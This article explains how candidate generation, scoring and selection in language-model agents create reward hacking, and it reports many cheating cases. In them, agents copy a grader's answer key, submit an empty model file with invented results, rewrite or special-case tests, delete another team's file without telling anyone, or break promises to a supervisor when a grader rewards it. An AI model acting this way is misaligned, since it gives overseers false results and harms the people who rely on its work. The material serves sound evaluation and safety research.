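# Proposer, scorer or selection: where optimization pressure sits in agents that generate candidates and pick one

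## How propose-then-select agents work

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over several steps. The model reads the task and the current state, writes a command or an answer, reads what happened, and repeats this until it submits a result. Because the model samples its text from a probability distribution, two runs on the same task can differ, and one may succeed where the other fails. Many agents use this variation by generating several candidates for the same job, rating them, and keeping the one with the best rating. This takes more computation but no further training of the model, and on programming tasks it can raise the success rate by several percentage points.

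The rating only approximates what the developers want, so a search for the highest rating turns up both good candidates and overrated ones, such as a program that passes the available tests without doing its job or a harmful answer that gets past a safety filter. Such a failure could start with the model that writes the candidates, the tests or model that rate them, or the way the system searches among them. To prevent it, developers need to know where it started, because retraining a model, repairing a test suite and searching less are different remedies with different drawbacks.

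### One coding agent, step by step

*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-repair system from Fujitsu whose parts are easy to tell apart. The system receives a bug report and the code, and must return a patch, which is a set of edits meant to fix the bug. The team tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. Each issue comes with a suite of tests that the agent never sees, and a patch counts as a fix only if it passes them.

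The *proposer* is the model that generates candidates. In Kozuchi this is Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model that the team ran on its own machines. It works on each issue eight times from scratch. In each run, it reproduces the bug, writes tests that expose it, collects tests that check nearby behaviour, edits the code and checks the result. The median run takes 490 calls to the model. The eight runs produce eight patches, of which 5.59 are distinct on average, and eight sets of tests.

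The *scorer* is whatever rates the candidates. Kozuchi's scorer contains no model. It executes the tests from each run against the patches from all the others, then averages the pass rates for each patch. Tests that guard existing behaviour get a weight of 0.7 and tests that expose the bug get 0.3, because the team regards breaking working code as the worse mistake. Other systems use a second language model as a judge, or a reward model. Developers build a reward model by having people compare pairs of answers, then training a model on those comparisons to give any new answer a single numerical score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

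The *selection rule* uses the scores to pick one candidate. Kozuchi takes the patch with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the shorter patch. Ties occurred on 304 of the 495 issues for which the team had complete records, so patch length decided most of those choices. The selected patches fixed 376 of the 500 issues in the team's own grading (374 on the official evaluator), compared with an average of 338.6 for a single run.

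The scorer and the selection rule do not always separate neatly. A pipeline from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab in effect uses two scorers in a row, each with its own selection rule. For each issue, the model produces ten pairs of an edit and a test. The pipeline uses the test results as votes to narrow the edits to three, and a further model-driven step makes the final choice.

### Where in the work the choice falls

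Kozuchi uses *best-of-n* over whole attempts. The proposer finishes n candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with a language model as the scorer. The model reads two attempts side by side and grades both. When such a judge gives each attempt only one whole-number grade, 27% of comparisons end in a tie, so Kwok and colleagues instead take the average of 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. With this finer score, they reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

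Sampling several whole attempts requires a separate copy of the environment for each, and an agent working on someone's own computer has only one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects among candidates at every action. At each turn, a generator model proposes N possible commands and a selector model picks one. The system executes only that command and adds its output to the history that both models read at the next turn. An attempt of fifty turns therefore contains fifty selections, whose effects can accumulate. With four or eight candidates per turn, this method improved accuracy by 5 to 10%. A variant that needs less computation, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), scores the model's initial action and samples alternatives only if the score falls below a threshold.

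Tree search chooses among unfinished solutions. The system keeps several partial solutions, extends some of them by a step, scores the results and chooses which to extend next, so it can return to an earlier branch when a later one scores poorly. In the Monte Carlo version, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey at length in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, the system keeps running statistics on how well each branch has done and divides its effort between promising branches and little-explored ones. Some of these systems score only finished solutions, while others use a *process reward model*, which rates the steps of unfinished work. Wei and colleagues also count as tree search some methods whose nodes are complete solutions, each a rewrite of its parent.

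Those methods come close to *evolutionary loops*, in which a selected candidate is used to generate the next round. The candidates are often programs or prompts that will serve many later tasks. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt optimizer GEPA revised instructions using feedback on earlier failures and kept the revisions that scored higher. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies the same idea to the software around a model. Three of four rounds of proposals produced a version good enough to replace the current one, and the score on the tasks used for selection rose from 58 to 80 out of 107. Unlike best-of-n, where every candidate comes from the same distribution, an evolutionary loop changes what the next round of candidates looks like with each selection.

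### Proxy score, true quality and exploits

The *proxy score* is what the scorer measures, and *true quality* is what the designers want. For Kozuchi, the proxy score is the weighted pass rate on the agent's own tests, and true quality is whether the patch repairs the bug. Nobody can observe true quality directly at scale, so experiments need a stand-in for it. SWE-bench uses hidden tests, and *SWE-bench Science* (2026) reports separate scores for public tests and for private tests kept outside the agent's workspace. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model on its labels, which gave them both scores for every answer. A stand-in has its own errors, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent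 measure measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

An *exploit* is a candidate that scores high because of an error in the scorer. For code, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) classifies a solution as a hack if its score on the proxy tests is above one threshold and its score on the gold tests is below another. This classification doesn't depend on intent, so a patch that passes weak tests by luck also counts as a hack.

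Agents do sometimes use tricks that look deliberate. The benchmark ImpossibleBench contains programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution can pass, so any pass is a cheat. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that when three Claude 5.5 models were tested in this setting, every unprompted cheat was special-case code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected output. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list a cruder cheat, in which coding agents rewrite the tests. Passing the provided tests does not make a fix correct, and *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that any selector that relies on test outcomes is vulnerable to the exploits those tests allow.

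*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent raises its proxy score through exploits while true quality stalls or falls. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures performance against a base policy, the behaviour before optimization. In a propose-then-select agent, the natural base policy is a single draw from the proposer, without selection. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define hacking as beginning at the point where further optimization still raises the expected proxy score but lowers expected true quality.

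These definitions distinguish ordinary failure from hacking. Kozuchi left 126 issues unresolved on the official evaluator, and in 115 of them the patch applied cleanly but failed the hidden tests for the bug. These failures alone do not show exploitation. On 92 issues, none of the eight runs produced a correct patch, so the selection rule would have returned a wrong one whatever the scorer did.

### How far selection can move the output

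*Optimization pressure* is the strength with which a procedure shifts output towards high proxy scores. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence* between the output of the whole system and that of the proposer alone. Write π(y) for the probability that the proposer produces output y in one draw, and q(y) for the probability that the system returns y after selection. Then

KL(q‖π) = the average, over outputs drawn from q, of log [q(y)/π(y)].

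The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and at 2.3 nats the system returns its typical outputs about ten times as often as a single draw would.

For best-of-n the number of candidates caps the divergence:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives at most 1.20 nats for n = 8, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Pressure therefore grows slowly. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in candidates adds at most about 2.3 nats.

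*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence, although many earlier papers had treated it as the exact value. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. More draws make the better answer nearly certain, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing. The bound is close to the true value when each single output is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one.

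A cap on KL gives limited protection against exploits. Wahi shows that if the scorer's error (proxy score minus true quality) always lies within a range of width M, selection can change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). With the best-of-n cap on KL, this bound exceeds M from n = 20 onwards and so rules nothing out. KL also measures how far the distribution shifts, but not in which direction. In Wahi's small example with three outputs, a shift of 0.013 nats towards the output that the scorer overrates leaves a larger gap between score and quality than a shift of 0.280 nats away from it, starting from the same distribution.

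### A rare exploit under best-of-n

Suppose the proposer produces some exploit with probability p in each draw, and the scorer ranks that exploit above everything else the proposer can write. Best-of-n then returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n draws contains it. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the system returns it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A developer who reads a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably never see an exploit with p = 0.001. With the same proposer and the same flaw in the scorer, the system returns that exploit 0.1% of the time at n = 1, about 9.5% at n = 100, and about 63% at n = 1,000.

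If training makes the exploit ten times as common, for instance because the developers rewarded the model for passing flawed tests, then p = 0.01, and with n = 100 the probability is again about 63%. For small p, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product of n and p. A tenfold increase in either therefore raises the probability by about the same amount.

Both increases depend on the scorer ranking the exploit highest. Beirami and colleagues derive the general case. If a share u of the proposer's output ranks below the exploit, best-of-n returns the exploit with probability (u + p)^n − u^n. If the exploit ranks last, u is zero and the probability is p^n, which quickly approaches zero as n grows. The table also shows an exploit that outranks 90% of the proposer's output.

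| Candidates (n) | Ranked first, p = 0.001 | Ranked first, p = 0.01 | Above 90% of outputs, p = 0.001 | Ranked last, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.38% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.0003% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the fourth column, an exploit with a good but not excellent score is picked more often with a little selection, peaks at about 0.39% near ten candidates, and then disappears as better-scoring answers crowd it out. A larger n favours the scorer's errors at the very top of its range, and the size of those errors depends on the tail of their distribution.

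The calculation assumes that draws are independent and that p is the same for every task, but real tasks differ. If an average of 0.001 comes from one task in a hundred where a tenth of the draws contain the exploit, and the other tasks have none, then best-of-100 returns exploits on about 1% of tasks instead of 9.5%. p can also be much larger than 0.001. In cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 took banned shortcuts in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If those rates held evenly across tasks, a pool of eight attempts would contain at least one cheat 70% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 53% for Claude 4.7 Opus, though whether the system returned it would depend on the scorer.

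### Changing one part at a time

A scorer may overrate only some exploits. If it ranks a share s of them first and the rest last, the probability of returning one becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n, or roughly s × n × p while that product is small. The proposer determines p, the chance that a candidate is an exploit. The scorer determines s, and the selection rule determines n, the number of candidates compared. Halving any of the three roughly halves the failure rate while the product is small, and setting any of them to zero eliminates the failures. A single failure isn't enough to identify which part is to blame, because every failure depends on all three.

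An experiment can separate the effects of the proposer, the scorer and the selection rule by holding two fixed and changing the third. To test the scorer, researchers keep the same candidates and rule and swap the tests or the judging model. To test the selection rule, they change the rule or the number of candidates, n, and keep both models the same. To test the proposer, they swap the generating model or train it further, and keep the scorer and n the same. Wahi adds that, for agents, the environment and available actions must also stay the same, because access to an answer key, for example, would change the results regardless of the other parts.

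Wahi's paper gives a small example in which all the quantities are known exactly. A proposer has five possible outputs with fixed probabilities, and the average true quality of a single draw is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scorer A gives its highest mark to a poor output that turns up once in 200 draws. With best-of-n selection, true quality rises to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and 0.10 at n = 1,000. Scorer B gives its highest mark to a worthless output that the proposer writes half of the time. Although only the scorer has changed, true quality is now close to zero by n = 8. An experiment that varies n with a single scorer therefore provides little evidence about other scorers.

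Bahrami and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a real agent, keeping the same eight patches per issue and changing how the system chose among them. When the system tested each patch only with the tests from its own run, its choices fixed an estimated 346 issues. A simple fixed ordering, without the cross-run scores, fixed 362, and the full scorer, with tests from all runs, fixed 376. A perfect choice would have fixed 408. The scorer therefore accounts for the 62-issue gap between the weakest method and a perfect choice. The proposer accounts for the other 92 issues, because it produced no correct patch for them. The comparison measures correctness, but the same design could be used to study exploits.

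Many comparisons change more than one part at once. If a team uses a stronger model both to write and to judge the candidates, any difference in the results could come from the proposer, the scorer or both. In this report, an experiment counts as evidence about a single part only if the other two stayed the same.

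## The proposer as the source of exploits

Selection can return only what the proposer writes, so even a badly flawed scorer cannot pick an exploit that the model never produces. The proposer sets the base rate p, the chance that a single attempt contains an exploit, and with it the number of candidates a system must draw before it is likely to find one. The number of independent candidates that gives an even chance is

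n = log 0.5 / log(1 − p),

or about 0.69/p when p is small. An exploit with p = 0.001 takes 693 candidates, and one with p = 0.1 takes seven.

The argument against treating the proposer as the main danger is that heavy search and a bad scorer turn its rare exploits into a problem. A model that cheats once in a thousand attempts will rarely cause trouble when a system uses its first answer or compares only a few, but it becomes dangerous when the system draws hundreds of candidates and uses a scorer that overrates the exploit.

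The opposing argument is that much of the search happens before deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), this stage now uses more computation than the initial training on text, and one recent model, Beam, went through more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Eight more candidates at deployment add little to a search of that size. If the training scorers had flaws, the model may produce exploits on its first draw, with no selection. It may also have learned how scorers tend to work, which could help it exploit ones not used in its training.

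Both arguments are valid, so the question is how large p is in real models and what changes it.

### Different models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, code optimization and file reconstruction. Each model worked in a closed environment with a command line and Python. There were no retries and no selection among attempts, so the results describe the proposer alone. One program checked the answers against hidden data, and a separate set of fixed rules searched the logs for six kinds of exploit, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

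In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps. It came across the grader's precomputed answers in a nearby folder and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the submission checker, inferred that the checker never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

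The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly by imitating example outputs, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in each of the four task families. If every task had these same exploit rates, a pool of eight R1-Zero attempts would contain at least one exploit 70% of the time, and V3 would need 199 attempts to match that.

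This comparison changes only the proposer, but it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The two models differ in all of their later training, and neither was built from the other. Reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's exploit rate, or imitation of well-behaved examples may have lowered V3's. Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association, and the other companies' models fit the pattern. OpenAI's rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to 11.8% for o3, which had extensive reinforcement learning. General ability does not explain the differences, since Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%) and Claude never used an exploit.

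More recent models differ even more in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A scorer that measured only free space would have given this run full marks.

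OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but rates also vary widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The tracker shows how much the choice of proposer matters, but it can't identify what causes the differences because these are finished products whose training is largely undisclosed.

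The table converts some of these rates into pool sizes, assuming each rate is the same on every task. The DeepSeek rates come from Thaman's benchmark and the others from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

| Proposer | Rate per attempt | Candidates for a 50% chance of at least one exploit | Candidates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 116 | 498 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 5 | 21 |
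| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 87 | 373 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 9 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 | 4 |

The models at the bottom of Gray Swan's ranking need hardly any selection to produce an exploit. For the models at the top, a pool of eight candidates is fairly safe, but a pool of several hundred is not.

A measured rate of zero doesn't rule out exploits either. Thaman saw none from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on the standard tasks, but the sample is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, a pool of 100 candidates would contain at least one exploit 73% of the time. Detection also misses some exploits, so Thaman's rates and those in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) are lower bounds. That benchmark counts a hack only when the agent enters a designated admin directory, and it records other ways of fooling the tests as honest work.

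### The same model on harder tasks and with other prompts

The same model's base rate also varies with the task. Thaman wrote harder variants of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, without changing the available exploits. The median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. In chains of linked tasks, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check. This matters for best-of-n because developers have most reason to draw many candidates on hard tasks, where p is also higher.

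Instructions can lower the rate of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with a prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the stricter prompt, and an added instruction made four models cheat more often. The method of cheating also shifted, from searching the web for published solutions towards probing the test infrastructure. For selection, a model with a different prompt is a different proposer, so developers should measure its cheating rate with the prompt they intend to use.

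The environment has a similar effect. When Thaman restricted file access, randomized intermediate outputs and added stricter checks, the same models' average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they solved barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Removing opportunities for exploits can therefore lower a high base rate without a new model.

### How reinforcement learning raises the base rate

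*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* followed one proposer through training on programming tasks with a flawed test program. One flaw let a solution return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The share of tests passed under this program rose to 0.86. On a complete set of tests, the score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks approached 65% of solutions. Even without best-of-n selection, a single sample from the finished model was more likely than not to be an exploit.

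During training, before hacking became common, the model also got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and then at describing how to exploit the difference. High scores on these questions were followed by later hacking, even when visible hacking was still rare. A low rate of hacking during training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

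A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives a way to calculate which behaviours spread. Let z be 1 if an output has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that training gives the output, with average w̄. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + transmission.

The covariance term measures selection. A trait spreads if outputs that have it receive more weight on average than the rest. The transmission term covers any change in the trait between the selected outputs and the model that learns from them. If the trait is an exploit and the transmission term is zero, the new rate is the old rate p times the exploit's average weight divided by w̄. An exploit that receives twice the average weight doubles its share in one step.

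A trait can spread in this way without causing high reward, as long as it occurs alongside something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems, using features of the model's internal activity as traits. A feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction in which selection moved it, but the size and course of the change varied. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) develops a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which so far have been mostly qualitative.

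Two simpler models suggest when training should favor exploits. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the starting model shapes what training goes on to reinforce. Training, like best-of-n, can only reward what the model already produces, so a low starting rate of exploits offers some protection. That protection is limited in the *Physics of RL* model, where more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over, even from a low starting probability. This is because working out what the grader checks can earn reward on nearly every task, while a habit that suits one kind of task earns reward only there. Both are mathematical toy models, so they provide hypotheses about large training runs rather than measurements.

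### Models that side with their grader

A model that does good work because developers want it behaves the same as one that does good work because the grader rewards it, as long as developers and the grader favor the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two motives by training two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

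The team applied this to checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
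|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The drop to 9% was the larger change, and it suggests that the checkpoint's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. During training, the checkpoints increasingly adopted the style that the grader supposedly preferred. When the documents instead gave users and OpenAI's leadership opposing preferences, the checkpoints' preference for one side changed comparatively little, so the trend is specific to graders. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise test, but mixed on two of the other evaluations. Training on reward hacking strengthened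 the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, while in Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

For propose-then-select systems, this weakens the assumption that the exploit rate p and the share s of exploits that the scorer ranks first are independent. A reward-seeking proposer with information about the scorer could target its errors, which would raise both p and s. Replacing the scorer might then redirect the exploits instead of stopping them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that when researchers blocked some exploits during training, the models moved to others that still earned reward. Højmark and colleagues measured single attempts, so the size of the effect under best-of-n is unknown.

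### Training on selected outputs

Selection can also move directly into the proposer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The current model writes n candidates for each training task.
2. A scorer rates them, and the developers keep the best one, or all those that pass.
3. The developers train the model to imitate the outputs they kept.
4. The new model becomes the proposer, and the cycle can begin again.

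Researchers call the repeated cycle *expert iteration*. They call it *distilling* best-of-n when the aim is for one draw from the new model to match the best of n draws from the old one. Lambert's outline of how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 includes such a stage between two stages of reinforcement learning.

Suppose the scorer ranks an exploit above everything else and the new model copies the selected outputs perfectly. After one round, the new model's exploit rate in a single draw is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same as the old system's rate with best-of-n. Applying the formula again gives 1 − (1 − p)^(n²) after the second round, and 1 − (1 − p)^(n^k) after k rounds. Four rounds with eight candidates each therefore produce the same exploit rate as one selection among 4,096 candidates, but use 32 candidates per task.

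| Rounds of training on the best of 8 | Equivalent single selection | Exploit ranked first | Exploit above 90% of the original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | best of 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | best of 8 | 0.8% | 0.38% |
| 2 | best of 64 | 6.2% | 0.009% |
| 3 | best of 512 | 40% | practically 0 |
| 4 | best of 4,096 | 98% | practically 0 |

After the fourth round, the system would still return the exploit 98% of the time if the developers switched selection off. An observer who looked only at the finished system would blame the proposer, although the original model produced the exploit only 0.1% of the time and the scorer was at fault. The usual measure, KL divergence between the system's output and that of its current proposer, would not show this history either, because it is zero for a single draw. Measured against the original model, the upper bound on the divergence rose from 1.20 nats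 after one round to 7.32 after four.

If training keeps every output that passes a test, exploits make up p/(p + g) of the training data, where g is the share of attempts that solve the task honestly and p is the share that pass through an exploit. That is 1.2% on an easy task with 80% honest solutions and 1% exploits, but 50% on a hard task where both shares are 1%. Further rounds with the same test leave the ratio unchanged, because the test accepts honest solutions and exploits equally. Pass-or-fail filtering is therefore dangerous mainly on hard tasks, where Thaman's results suggest that exploits are also more frequent to begin with.

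Højmark and colleagues deliberately used such a filter to build a model with a known preference. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the grader, kept only the attempts whose final action did so, and had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction. After training on these attempts, the model followed the grader without the instruction. On one point of programming style, its behaviour differed by 81 percentage points depending on whether the invented documents assigned a preference to the grader or to users.

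Real training does not copy outputs perfectly, and a trait can fade once nothing favours it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a model a trait by training it on text about owls, then trained each new generation on numbers produced by the previous one. The trait appeared in 55.6% of test outputs in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, compared with none of 300 from the original model. Imperfect copying can also spread a trait further than intended. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on hacks in low-stakes tasks carried over to unseen high-stakes tasks.

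Measurements of a scorer can become outdated as the proposer changes. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a program that verifies what agents do in a simulated smartphone and that developers can also use for training. It combines exact checks with a language model that judges free text, and includes checks against hacking. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model alone. That figure depends on the attempts as well as the verifier. If a later model produced as many undetected exploits as honest solutions, only half of the accepted attempts would be correct, even with the same verifier.

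Models do find gaps in the scoring during training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With two scoring methods, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A scorer that compared two investigations side by side was more resistant to these exploits.

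Repairing the scorer afterwards may not remove the exploits the proposer has learned. When *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* switched from the flawed tests to the complete ones, visible hacking declined, but the model could still recognise and explain exploits, and hacking returned quickly once the flawed tests came back. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can make training favour hacks that the monitor misses. To keep exploits out of the final proposer, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confined what the model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the deletion could also prevent hacks that the monitors had missed, while the models still learned the intended task.

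## The scorer: how reward models are exploited in reranking

Reranking, or best-of-n over finished answers, can exploit a scorer's errors even when the proposer has never learned to exploit them. Reward models, tests and judges all score some candidates wrongly, and keeping the highest-scoring one favours those they overrate. Reranking therefore returns overrated answers more often than the proposer generates them. The harm depends on how large the errors can get and which candidates they affect.

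### Why the winner's score is too high

In an auction, each bidder estimates what the item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the winner tends to overpay even if the estimates are right on average. Khalaf and colleagues describe the same *winner's curse* in best-of-n, where adding candidates makes the top score more likely to greatly exceed the true quality.

In the simplest model, the score is the sum of true quality Q and an independent error E, both normally distributed with mean 0. The average quality of a candidate with score s is then

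E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

Gao and colleagues use this formula as their baseline for reward-model error. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's lead over an average candidate is real and the rest is luck. The table gives averages for this case, in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
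| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The score predicts quality poorly, but the selected candidate's quality still rises with n throughout the table. At every n, the noisy scorer achieves 71% of the gain that a perfect one would. If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the winner's lead in score would reflect higher quality, but selection would still help. Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell at high n, so their reward models must have had a different kind of error.

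### When more candidates bring only more error

Because normal distributions have thin tails, two moderately high draws are much more likely than one extreme draw. In the example above, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3 as from average quality and an error of 6. A good deal of a high score therefore reflects real quality.

This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study systems that accept only outputs scoring above a threshold. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error meets a slightly stronger heavy-tail condition, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted outputs then returns to the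 proposer's average without selection. Best-of-n behaves similarly because the winner of a larger pool tends to have a higher score, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

Suppose that the probability of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. In a pool of n candidates, on average one has an error above √n, which is 10 for n = 100 and 100 for n = 10,000. Between those two pool sizes, the best quality in the pool rises only from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations. As the pool grows, the winner is increasingly decided by the largest error, and the candidate with that error has only average expected quality. A limit on KL divergence does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach any average score while its divergence from the original policy stays close to zero, because it needs to move only a tiny amount of probability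 onto the extreme values.

They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat. An automated search for token sequences with very high scores found only sequences with modest scores. These results suggest that the model's errors are light-tailed, although 16,000 samples are too few to show much about outputs that occur once in a million draws.

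Light-tailed error guarantees that quality keeps rising only if the error is also independent of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality is normally distributed and the scorer is exactly right about every output more than one standard deviation from average. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality, yet a score above 4 comes from a mediocre output more than 500 times as often as from an excellent one. At very high thresholds, nearly all accepted outputs come from the top edge of the mediocre range, where the smallest error is enough to pass. Their average quality therefore levels off at one standard deviation above average (the paper incorrectly gives zero), whereas with an independent normal error it would keep rising.

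If the scorer's error is independent of quality, a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so selection cannot make the average output worse than a single unselected draw. At worst, heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of the extra samples. If average quality does fall below that of a single draw, the scorer must be overrating bad outputs in particular.

### Common and rare errors

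The full numbers behind Wahi's five-output example, in which only the scorer changes, show how much depends on which output the scorer overrates.

| Output | Probability per draw | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

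Each scorer's largest error is 0.90, but A makes it on the rarest output and B on the most common one.

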